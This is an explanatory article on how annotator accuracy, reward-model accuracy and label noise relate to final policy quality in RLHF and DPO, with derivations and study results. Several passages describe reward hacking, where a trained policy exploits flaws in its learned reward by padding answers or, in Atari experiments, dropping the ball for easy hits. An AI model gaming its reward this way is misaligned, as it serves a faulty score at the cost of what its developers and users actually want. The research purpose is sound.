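# Annotator accuracy, reward model accuracy and policy quality in preference learning

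## What is measured at each stage of preference learning

Preference learning trains a language model on comparisons. People, or other models, read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training makes the language model more likely to give the kind of answer they prefer. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to build ChatGPT. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces its modern form to two research groups that independently proposed learning from preferences in 2011.

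Comparisons are useful when nobody can write down what a good answer is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish. Most readers can say which poem they like more, even though neither is correct or incorrect.

Preference learning usually runs in stages, with separate scores for the labels, the reward model trained on them, and the finished language model. Developers often assume that a gain at one stage carries through to the next. They rely on this assumption when they pay for more careful labelling or pick the top reward model on a leaderboard, because the early scores cost much less to obtain than the final one. Whether the assumption holds depends largely on what each score measures.

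### From a comparison to a reward model

Suppose a developer has fine-tuned a language model on example conversations so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing text. In reinforcement learning terms, this model is the policy. The developer gives it the prompt "Why does bread dough rise?" and samples two answers. Answer A explains in two sentences that yeast feeds on sugar and gives off carbon dioxide, which the gluten traps. Answer B attributes the rise to warm kitchen air in three confident paragraphs. A labeller picks A. The prompt, the two answers and the labeller's choice make up one preference pair.

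Annotator accuracy is the share of an annotator's choices between responses that match a trusted reference. If the responses explain how to bake bread, a baking textbook could serve as the reference. Poems about goldfish have no such reference, so developers instead measure how often annotators agree with one another. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022 that the annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed about 73% of the time.

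Agreement is a weaker measure than accuracy. Two labellers who both wrongly choose answer B because of its confident tone agree perfectly. Noise lowers agreement, but bias that the labellers share does not. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data have high noise and low bias, while model-written data have low noise and high bias, so comparing the two by agreement will tend to make model labellers look better than they are.

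The next stage is the reward model, which learns from many preference pairs to give any answer a score. It is usually a language model whose word-predicting output layer the developer has replaced with one that produces a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. (Some developers use a generative reward model, which writes out its reasons before giving a verdict.) The labels contain choices and no scores, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons. It takes the probability that a labeller chooses $y_c$ over $y_r$ to be

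$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_c)}}{e^{r(x,y_c)}+e^{r(x,y_r)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Training then minimises the average of the negative logarithm of this probability over the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big)\big].$$

If the reward model scores response A at 1.2 and response B at 0.4, the gap of 0.8 corresponds to a 69% chance that a labeller prefers A. The loss on this pair is 0.37 if the labeller picked A and 1.17 if the labeller picked B. In the second case, training would push the scores toward the opposite order. Adding 100 to both scores would not change the probability or the loss, because both depend only on the gap.

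Developers grade a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which it scores the preferred answer higher. A correctly ranked pair counts as one success whether the scores differ by 0.01 or 10. Ranking accuracy therefore doesn't measure reward variance, which is how widely the scores spread over the answers a given policy is likely to produce.

A reward model's measured accuracy also depends on the format of the test. With two answers per prompt, guessing gives 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a public test of reward models, mostly sets one correct answer against three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25%. A reward model that ranks 80% of pairs correctly would pick the best of four answers only about half the time if its three comparisons were independent (0.8 cubed is 0.51).

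A reward model's accuracy can also depend on where the test answers came from. On-policy accuracy is ranking accuracy on answers sampled from the policy being trained, and off-policy accuracy is ranking accuracy on answers from any other source. Answers A and B came from the starting policy. After training changes that policy, it will write different answers about bread, and the reward model may rank them more or less accurately than it ranked A and B.

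### From a reward model to a policy

The developer now trains the policy to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, give the usual objective:

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy being trained and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting policy. The first term is the average score of the policy's own answers. The second is the KL penalty, which grows as $\pi_\theta$ moves away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets its weight.

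The usual way to climb this objective is policy-gradient training, which makes answers that score above average more likely and the rest less likely. Imagine that the policy writes four new answers to the bread question and the reward model scores them 1.2, 0.9, 0.4 and −0.5. The average is 0.5, so the first two become more probable and the last two less. The common algorithms differ mainly in how they work out "above average":

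- RLOO compares each answer with the mean of the others. The top answer gets 1.2 minus 0.27, or 0.93.
- GRPO subtracts the mean of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives the top answer 1.09.
- PPO trains an additional model to predict the score to expect at each point in the answer, and uses that prediction as the baseline. It also clips the update, so that one batch of answers cannot change the policy too much. GRPO in its standard form keeps the clipping and drops the additional model.

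The KL penalty is easy to estimate from the same samples. For each answer, the training code takes the log-probability under the current policy and subtracts the log-probability under the starting policy. If the two values are −40 and −46, the difference is 6. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the setting that Malik and colleagues used for PPO, the penalty subtracts 0.3 from the answer's reward. The penalty is largest for text that the current policy often writes but the starting policy would almost never have written, and the reward model is likely to have seen the fewest examples of such text.

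Developers can use a reward model without training the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the user gets the one with the highest score, which for the four bread answers above is the one at 1.2. This takes n answers' worth of computing per question, but it needs no training run, so it is a convenient way to test a reward model. It is a less demanding test than policy-gradient training, because best-of-n can only choose among answers that the starting policy already writes, whereas a trained policy can drift toward answers that nobody anticipated when collecting the labels.

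Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes a different shortcut and trains the policy on the preference pairs themselves, without querying a reward model during training. It works because the objective above has a known solution: the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Turning that around expresses the reward as $h(x,y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley-Terry loss that term appears in both scores and cancels, which leaves

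$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(h(x,y_c)-h(x,y_r)\big)\big].$$

For the bread pair, DPO widens the gap between the probability of A and the probability of B from its starting value. It can do this while both probabilities fall, as long as B's falls further. Lambert reports that both often fall, and that some researchers suspect the lost probability goes to answers outside the training data. DPO has no separate reward model to grade, so a developer who uses it scores the labels and then the policy.

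### What each measurement costs

Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human preference label at about $1 or more, sometimes above $10, and the price of a label from a strong model at under one cent. UltraFeedback, a popular open dataset, has roughly 61,000 pairs in the version that Ivison and colleagues used. At those prices, human labels for that many pairs would cost between about $61,000 and $610,000, and model labels at most about $610. Human labels also take time. Lambert describes a typical contract as six weeks of weekly batches, with much of the early material wasted. Checking annotator accuracy means paying for a second, more trusted opinion on some of the pairs.

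Measuring ranking accuracy takes little compute once a test exists. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, so a developer has to score several thousand answers but doesn't have to train anything. Kaufmann and colleagues list being able to evaluate the reward model in isolation among the benefits of training it separately from the policy.

Measuring policy quality requires training a policy, which can take a lot of computing. For Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, a sweep of DPO learning rates took about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs for each job. Its longest reinforcement learning run continued for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. That run rewarded automatically checkable answers instead of using a reward model's scores, so it is only a rough guide to how much computing RLHF takes. Lambert estimates that finding a good recipe can take 10 to 100 times the computing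 of the final few runs. Researchers design their studies around these demands. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with best-of-n, which doesn't require training a policy, and trained policies with PPO on 17.

Measurements of policy quality are noisy. Olmo 3 repeated its evaluations on the same models and found a standard deviation of about 1.5 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, compared with 0.2 on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. A one-point gain on GPQA from a new reward model could therefore easily be due to chance. Training adds more randomness, since two runs that differ only in their random seed can produce noticeably different policies.

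### How anyone knows that the final policy is better

A developer wants the policy to give good answers, but nobody can measure the quality of answers directly either. That quality is called the ground-truth reward, and the imperfect score that the policy trains on is called the proxy reward. To compare the two, an experimenter needs a stand-in for the ground truth, and four are common.

Researchers often simulate human preferences with a strong reward model, which they treat as the ground truth and use to label the preference pairs. They then train a second, usually weaker reward model on those labels, train the policy on the second model's scores, and grade the policy with the first. This lets them grade as many outputs as they want at almost no cost, with no error relative to the simulated ground truth, and add errors to the labels on purpose. However, real people may disagree with the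 first reward model in ways that this kind of simulation won't reveal.

A second method is to have a language model judge the policy's answers. Such judges have known biases. GPT-4, for years the usual choice, favoured longer answers and answers that resembled its own. AlpacaEval, a widely used test with such a judge, eventually added a correction for length. If one model labels the training pairs and a similar model judges the result, any bias they share will also show up as an improvement.

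Benchmark scores are the third proxy for policy quality. Ivison and colleagues used 11 benchmarks, covering factual knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following, and averaged the results by category. Benchmarks are more objective when their answers can be checked, but they cover only what their designers thought to include, and mostly leave out everyday questions, such as ones about bread.

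The last measure is user votes, for instance on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from anonymous models. Votes come closest to the preferences that the process is meant to capture, but they can conflict with a developer's other goals, such as safety. When Ivison and colleagues used DPO to train a policy on Arena votes from 2023, its instruction-following score rose from 44.2 to 50.8, while its safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3.

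### When an early score can stand in for the outcome

A surrogate metric is an early, easily obtained measurement that people use in place of the outcome they care about. Annotator accuracy and ranking accuracy both serve as surrogates for policy quality. This use is legitimate only if a change in the surrogate predicts a change in policy quality across different ways of changing the surrogate, which is a much stronger condition than correlation.

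Improving a surrogate measure can worsen the outcome it is correlated with, as happened with two heart drugs. After a heart attack, patients with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, and doctors prescribed them widely, assuming this would reduce deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested that assumption in patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already been shown to suppress, and found that the drugs increased deaths. In the final results, from 1991, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

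Suppose that, across the reward models on a leaderboard, higher ranking accuracy goes with better policies. The more accurate reward models may all have started from stronger language models, which could improve the policy in ways that accuracy does not measure. A developer who then raises accuracy in another way, such as with cleaner labels or longer training, may not get a better policy. Testing whether higher accuracy itself improves policies requires raising it in several ways and training a policy each time.

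A chain of surrogates is shakier than any one of its links. Let A be annotator accuracy, B ranking accuracy and C the quality of the policy, measured over many training runs. Suppose A and B correlate at 0.7, and so do B and C. It is tempting to conclude that A and C must be at least moderately correlated, but this does not follow. Rescale all three to mean 0 and variance 1, and write

$$A = 0.7B + u, \qquad C = 0.7B + v,$$

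where $u$ and $v$ are the parts of A and C that are uncorrelated with B. Each has variance $1-0.7^2=0.51$. The correlation of A and C is then $0.49+\mathrm{cov}(u,v)$, and the covariance of two quantities with variance 0.51 can be anything from −0.51 to 0.51. So the correlation of A and C lies somewhere between −0.02 and 1. For links of strength $a$ and $b$ the limits are

$$ab \pm \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)},$$

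and for positive $a$ and $b$ the lower limit is above zero only if $a^2+b^2$ is greater than 1.

Multiplying the two correlations to get 0.49 is correct only if $u$ and $v$ are uncorrelated, and they might be correlated for ordinary reasons. For example, a team with a fixed budget might pay for more accurate labels and so afford fewer of them, on a narrower range of prompts. Its reward model may do no better on the usual test, and its policy may do worse on the topics the labels no longer cover. In such runs $u$ is high and $v$ is low.

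The longer the chain of correlations, the less it guarantees about the correlation between its ends. If measured quality is only a proxy for the quality one wants, three links connect annotator accuracy to the real goal. If each link is a correlation of 0.8, the correlation between the two ends could be as low as −0.35. Even at 0.9 per link, it is only guaranteed to be at least 0.22. The true correlation may well be comfortably positive, but the separate links don't determine it, so one has to measure the two ends together.

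Training tests the surrogate further, because the policy changes in whatever direction raises the proxy reward. Overoptimization is training so hard on the proxy reward that the ground-truth reward stalls or falls. When the policy does this by exploiting a flaw in the proxy, researchers call it reward hacking. If the labellers of the bread question and similar questions slightly favoured long answers, the reward model would learn this preference. Early in training the effect might be harmless, since fuller answers are often better. Later the policy would pad every answer while the proxy reward kept rising.

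Overoptimization differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy may score well on new prompts too, but the score itself is faulty. Lambert describes a 2022 test by Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who split a preference dataset in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained a policy on the scores of one reward model and graded it with the other. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second. Overoptimization probably starts earlier than that, since both reward models learned from the same pool of labels and comparing them would not reveal mistakes common to the whole pool.

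A larger KL penalty keeps the policy closer to its starting point, which limits the damage but slows improvement. Lambert doubts that any such measure can entirely remove the problem as long as the reward is a learned model.

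## What wrong labels do to a reward model and to the policy

Random labelling mistakes do little harm to a reward model's accuracy. With a quarter of its training labels wrong, a reward model can still rank most answers correctly, though with less confidence. Policy quality may fall more than you would expect from the reward model's accuracy. Mistakes that consistently favour one kind of answer do more harm, because the reward model learns them as if they were preferences.

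### How many labels are wrong

Agreement between annotators gives a rough idea of how many labels are wrong. The 73% agreement among the InstructGPT annotators doesn't mean that 27% of their labels were wrong. Suppose that every pair has one right choice and that each annotator independently misses it with probability $e$. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$(1-e)^2+e^2=0.73,$$

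which gives an error rate of about 16%. For comparisons of summaries, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, cite a slightly higher agreement rate of 76%.

Open-ended instructions seem to be harder. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built *AlpacaFarm*, a simulator for preference learning, and hired crowdworkers to check it against. A single crowdworker matched the majority vote of three others only 66% of the time. Under the same assumptions, each crowdworker would be wrong about 26% of the time, even though these were the 16 best of 34 applicants on a qualifying test. If the workers shared some mistakes, the true error rate was higher still. If they had different tastes, part of the disagreement was not error.

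*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) lists disagreement rates of 19–37% for human labellers and 15–34% for model labellers on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions.

Another approach is to run software that flags suspicious labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used this method and estimated error rates of 1.4% for the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, 39% for Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 48% for SHP, which consists of Reddit replies. The SHP estimate is hard to take literally. If 48% of the labels were random errors, even a perfect reward model would disagree with 48% of them, yet Gao and colleagues cite a reward model that disagrees with only 26%.

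### Random flips shrink the gap between two answers

Return to the bread question, and suppose that 90% of careful readers would prefer answer A. Now let each label flip with probability $e$, whatever the answers contain. A label favours A if a reader preferred A and the label did not flip, or if a reader preferred B and it did. A true preference probability $p$ therefore becomes

$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e.$$

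With $e$ at 0.3, the 90% preference for A becomes 66%. Subtracting one half from both sides shows what has happened to the order:

$$p'-\tfrac12=(1-2e)\big(p-\tfrac12\big).$$

When $e$ is below 0.5, the factor $1-2e$ is positive and most labels favour the better answer. At 0.5 the labels carry no information, and above 0.5 most of them favour the worse answer.

A Bradley-Terry reward model learns scores for two answers so that the gap between them matches the log-odds that one is preferred to the other. For the bread pair, flipping 30% of the labels reduces that gap from 2.20 to 0.66. The last column below shows how many times as many labels are needed, compared with no flips, to tell which of two nearly equal answers is better. This ratio is $1/(1-2e)^2$, where $e$ is the fraction of labels flipped, because flips shrink the gap between such answers by a factor of $1-2e$ and sampling error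 falls only with the square root of the number of labels.

| Flip rate | Labels favouring A | Score gap | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 1 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 1.6 |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 2.8 |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 25 |
| 45% | 54% | 0.16 | 100 |

As the share of wrong labels rises, the damage grows slowly at first and then very fast. A dataset with many more labels than the reward model needs could have 20% of them flipped without much loss of accuracy, but few datasets could have 45% flipped with so little loss.

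Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model needs only to put answers in the right order, since any score that preserves the order will pick out the best one. By that standard, random label flips only increase the amount of data needed. The standard suits best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores, but policy training also depends on the size of the gaps between them. If every gap shrank to a third of its size, the policy would move less from its starting point under the same KL coefficient $\beta$, and the developer would have to cut $\beta$ to a third to compensate. Smaller gaps also lower the reward variance, which can slow policy-gradient training.

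Changing $\beta$ can't fully repair the damage, because flips shrink large gaps more than small ones. With 30% flips, no pair can have a gap above 0.85, the log-odds of 70%. The gap for a pair on which 99% of readers agree falls from 4.60 to 0.83, barely more than the 0.66 for the bread pair. The reward model therefore has trouble distinguishing a terrible answer from a weak one.

A developer who knows the flip rate can put it into the training loss. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, assumed that annotators respond at random 10% of the time, so they fitted $0.9P+0.05$, rather than the reward model's prediction $P$, to the labels. This is the flip formula with $e$ at 0.05, since half of the random responses are right by chance. Because the loss allows for some mistakes, the reward model can keep its full reward gaps.

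### Wrong labels in the test set

Test labels usually come from the same people as training labels, so they contain mistakes too. Suppose the reward model ranks a share $a$ of the test pairs correctly, the labels are right on a share $q$, and the two sets of errors are independent. The reward model matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy is

$$m = aq+(1-a)(1-q) = (1-q)+(2q-1)\,a.$$

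If test labels are right 75% of the time and their errors are independent of the reward model's, a reward model with true accuracy $a$ has an expected measured accuracy of $0.25+0.5a$. A model with a true accuracy of 90% therefore scores 70%, and a perfect one scores 75%. The label errors halve the difference between the two models, from 10 percentage points to 5, so a developer would need at least four times as many test pairs to detect it.

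One can solve the formula for $a$, but the result is sensitive to $q$, which nobody knows exactly. A score of 70% implies a true accuracy of 90% if the labels are right 75% of the time, and 93% if they are right 73% of the time.

A score above 75% on this test would be a warning that the reward model has learned some of the labellers' mistakes. A perfect reward model would disagree with every wrong label, so a model can only score above 75% by agreeing with some of them.

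### How much accuracy reward models lose

Shen and colleagues tested the effect of flipped labels by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random share of the training pairs. They trained reward models on four public datasets, starting from four base models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They reported that performance held until they had flipped 30–40% of the labels.

Saying that accuracy "held" slightly overstates the result. With 30% of the labels flipped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, depending on the dataset and base model. If the best accuracy was 70%, keeping 79% of it would leave 55%, which is close to guessing. Most combinations kept more than 90%, however, so the general finding stands.

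The reward models' confidence changed much more. As Shen and colleagues raised the flip rate, the predicted probabilities that the preferred answer would win clustered around 0.5, as the derivation predicts. This was partly an improvement, because the reward model trained on UltraFeedback's original labels had been overconfident. Flipping 30% of those labels reduced the average gap between the reward model's confidence and its accuracy from 0.183 to 0.086.

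Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, ran a similar test on graded labels. They used HelpSteer2, a dataset that rates each comparison on seven levels, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". They replaced a share of the labels with levels drawn at random, trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on the result, and scored it on two public tests, RewardBench (the predecessor of RewardBench 2) and RM-Bench.

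Redrawing a label at random is milder than flipping it, because the new label points the wrong way only three times in seven. It is a tie once in seven and correct three times in seven. For each share of labels redrawn, the second column below gives the share expected to point the wrong way, assuming the original labels were all correct and none were ties.

| Labels redrawn | Pointing the wrong way | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
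|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

The reward model still learned a good deal with three quarters of its labels redrawn, but learned nothing useful when all of them were random. Differences of a few points are probably chance. For instance, RewardBench's reasoning score rose from 61.9% with half the labels redrawn to 72.4% with three quarters redrawn.

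Afsharrad and colleagues also tried shifting labels up or down by one level. This did almost no harm, and the RewardBench score was 84.6% even with every label shifted. That makes sense because a one-level shift can turn a slight preference into a tie but not into the opposite preference.

### How much the policy loses

A policy can get worse even where reward model accuracy looks stable. Gao and colleagues measured this with DPO, where label noise affects the policy directly. Their policy was a language model with 770 million parameters, and an 11-billion-parameter reward model served as the ground truth. For each prompt, they sampled eight answers from the starting policy and grouped them into four pairs. They labelled the pairs with the ground-truth model, corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels, and trained the policy on them. They then counted how often its answers beat those of the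 starting policy.

The win rate fell as noise rose on both tasks, summarising Reddit posts and holding helpful conversations. Ten more percentage points of wrong labels lowered the win rate by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. The trained policy still beat its starting point with 45% of the labels wrong, and did worse only when the labels were completely random. The win rate fell fastest at around the same flip rates where the number of labels needed, in the last column of the first table, rises sharply.

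A stronger KL penalty did not protect the policy from wrong labels, and in some cases made the policy worse. Removing the pairs with the least certain labels helped with some types of noise.

With a reward model in the loop, noise can also cause overoptimization. Dubois and colleagues found that policies trained on human labels improved for a while and then got worse as training continued. The same happened with labels from a pool of 13 simulated annotators, based on OpenAI's models, after the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels. With consistent labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, the policy kept improving, so simulating annotators this way would have misled anyone trying to decide when to stop training.

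To find the cause of the overoptimization, they trained reward models on four kinds of labels (from one GPT-4 prompt or the whole pool, each with and without flips) and tested them with best-of-n. Win rates kept rising with n when no labels were flipped, but rose and then fell when some were. The flips caused most of this effect, and the variety of annotators contributed some. Of the flip rates they tried (0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%), 25% was the lowest that produced overoptimization.

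This is consistent with the derivation, in which flips leave the order of answers intact, because the derivation describes a reward model with unlimited data, and Dubois and colleagues had comparisons for only 10,000 instructions. Flips shrink the part of each score that reflects quality, while the reward model's estimation errors stay as large as before or grow. When best-of-n picks the highest-scoring of a thousand answers, it is therefore more likely to pick one that the reward model has overrated. A test on random pairs would barely detect this, since it rarely includes such extreme answers.

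The same experiment also shows that policy quality depends on more than the noise rate. When people judged the outputs, the starting policy won 44% of comparisons against an older OpenAI model. PPO on the noisy simulated labels won 43%, so training brought no improvement. PPO on the consistent GPT-4 labels won 50%, but PPO on labels from real crowdworkers won 55%, even though the crowdworkers were much less consistent than GPT-4. Presumably their labels, though noisy, reflected what the human judges liked.

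The harm from wrong labels also varied in the Atari study. Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on nine video games, using up to 6,800 comparisons of short clips, and used the game's score as the ground truth. Their human annotators mislabeled 5–10% of comparisons. When the researchers added errors at that rate to simulated labels, scores fell little in most games but dropped significantly in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where rewards are rare.

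In Ibarz and colleagues' experiments, random mistakes explained only part of the gap between human and simulated labels. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, the annotators prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent would sometimes drop the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, they penalized dying, which the game's score doesn't, and the agent became passive. Collecting more labels of the same kind could not have fixed these problems.

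### Errors that depend on the example

Randomly flipped labels cancel out because they favour no particular kind of answer, but errors that depend on the answers' content may not, even when they are rare.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use a more general version of the flip formula, with separate rates for the two directions of error:

$$p' = (1-\mu-\nu)\,p+\nu.$$

Suppose 40% of careful readers prefer the longer of two answers ($p = 0.4$). Hurried labellers who should choose the shorter answer choose the longer one 30% of the time ($\nu = 0.3$), and they make the opposite mistake 10% of the time ($\mu = 0.1$). The longer answer then gets $(1-\nu-\mu)p+\nu = 0.6\times0.4+0.3 = 0.54$, or 54%, of the labels. The labels favour the longer answer even though most careful readers prefer the shorter one and both error rates are well below half. Collecting more of these labels would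 only increase the reward model's confidence in the wrong order.

Sun and colleagues model a labeller as adding a personal bias to the true score of each answer and picking the answer with the higher total. If the biases differ at random between labellers, they act as noise, and with a suitable distribution they produce exactly the Bradley-Terry model. A preference for longer answers that most labellers share does not average out, so the reward model learns a bonus for length on top of the true score.

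A reward model that has learned to favour confident wrong answers can have a higher measured accuracy than a perfect one. Suppose a tenth of all pairs contain a confident wrong answer, which labellers choose 60% of the time, and labellers make mistakes on 5% of the other pairs. Overall, only 10.5% of the labels are wrong. A perfect reward model agrees with 95% of the ordinary labels and 40% of the rest, so its measured accuracy is 89.5%. A reward model that favours the confident wrong answers but is otherwise perfect agrees with 60% of the rest, so it scores 91.5%. A policy trained on the second reward model will write more of these answers, so the reward model may be wrong on much more than a tenth of the pairs it has to score.

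Gao and colleagues compared random flips with two types of noise that produce more mistakes on close pairs, and found that all three did similar harm at the same noise rate. None of the three favoured a particular kind of answer, so their finding that the noise rate matters more than the type probably doesn't extend to biases that annotators share.

A study of simulated robots shows that a reward model can rank test pairs accurately and still produce a poor policy. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on comparisons of robot movements, including those of a robot arm that feeds a patient with a spoon. One reward model for the feeding task, trained on error-free labels, ranked 97.6% of test pairs correctly but had learned the wrong rule. In nearly all of its training examples, the spoon approached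 the mouth from the front, so the model rewarded moving the spoon further in that direction, even past the mouth and behind the head. The policy trained on this reward model fed the patient successfully 60% of the time, compared with 99% for a policy trained on the true reward.

They then simulated labellers who make mistakes mostly when two movements are almost equally good. Test accuracy was at least as high as with error-free labels, but the policies did far worse. In one set of runs, fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong.

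To see why, Tien and colleagues measured how far each learned reward was from the true one, on a scale where 0 means that the two are equivalent. The answer depended on where they measured it:

| Labels used for training | Distance on training data | Distance on situations met in policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| With mistakes on close pairs | 0.136 | 0.164 |

The reward learned from faulty labels was closer to the true reward on its own training data, but further from it on the situations the robot reached while learning. These results are averages over three runs of one task, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but they fit the pattern of high test accuracy and poor policies.

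A likely explanation is that close comparisons carry the most useful information. Almost any rule separates spilling the food from delivering it, but separating "bring the spoon to the mouth" from "move the spoon forward" takes a comparison of two fairly good movements, and those are the comparisons that get mislabeled. The reward model then relies on whatever else correlates with success in the training data. Tien and colleagues found that larger datasets with the same share of wrong labels appeared to make the policy worse, whereas more data should have helped if the errors simply cancelled.

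Correcting errors of this kind can improve the policy considerably. CleanRM used labels that each mark a single answer as good or bad. It kept 5% of the labels clean and corrupted the rest, with a chance of error that depended on another reward model's score for the answer. It then used the clean labels to estimate the chance of error for every example and adjusted the training loss to offset it. Using one error rate for all examples gave only between a quarter and just over half of the improvement, depending on the dataset.

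Pan and colleagues then trained two policies with GRPO on the scores of each reward model and tested them on three sets of unsafe requests. For the policy based on Qwen3-8B, a Chinese open-weight model, the safety scores were:

| Safety test | No correction | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.665 | 0.794 |
| FFT | 0.287 | 0.515 |
| DAN | 0.595 | 0.750 |

They also trained policies with four rival methods of handling noise. Ranking all six reward models by how well they predicted clean test labels in the main comparison gives the same order as ranking the policies by safety score, on all three tests and for both policies. This is an unusually clear case of better labels leading to a better reward model and then to a better policy. However, the six reward models differed only in how they handled label noise, and the tests measured only safety, which a policy could improve by refusing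 more requests.

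## Whether more accurate annotators produce a better policy

More accurate annotators probably lead to better policies in many cases, but few experiments have tested the whole chain from annotator accuracy to policy quality. A researcher could test it directly by collecting two sets of labels for the same preference pairs, one more accurate than the other, and training a policy on each. Most research on helping annotators evaluates the labels without training a policy on them. Studies that do train policies usually compare sources of labels that differ in more than accuracy. A further complication is that people who judge the starting policy's answers well may misjudge the trained policy's answers.

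### Experiments that stop at the label

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, an OpenAI language model trained to point out mistakes in code. To produce its training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and then rated critiques of the altered code. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, who spent about 50 minutes reviewing each example. Contractors who started from its critique wrote more complete reviews than those working alone, and reported fewer imaginary bugs than CriticGPT did by itself.

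They also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one annotator had already rated flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person who read the critique substantially lowered the rating 24% of the time. Second annotators working without critiques gave similarly poor ratings 6% of the time. But those answers hadn't been selected as suspicious, so the two figures aren't quite comparable.

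McAleese and colleagues assume that catching more bugs will give a better policy. They did not train a policy on the improved labels, which they describe as the ideal evaluation but too expensive. They also say the assumption could fail if critics remove some human biases but introduce new, consistent ones. Published tests of this assumption with human annotators still seem scarce.

Another way to help annotators is debate, in which two copies of a model argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific topics. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas talking to a single model that argued for one answer made no significant difference. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to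 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance.

Debate seems to help an AI judge only if the critic can spot errors the judge misses. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a critic agree or disagree with a stronger model's solutions to coding and logic problems. The judge's labels improved in three of five model pairings, mainly because the judge accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. Accepting a wrong solution is the more dangerous mistake in training because it rewards the policy for bad work. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them.

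A developer can also divide the work between people and models. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, did this for fact-checking 1,918 sentences from Google's Gemini models. Individual human raters were right 75.1% of the time and an AI rater 87.7%. However, on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of human raters. Giving those sentences to people therefore raised overall accuracy by

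$$\frac{280}{1918}\times(71.3-60.5)\approx 1.6 \text{ points},$$

to 89.3%. Showing the raters evidence that the AI had found online raised it further, to 91.3%. Showing them the AI's verdict and confidence made them rely on it too much.

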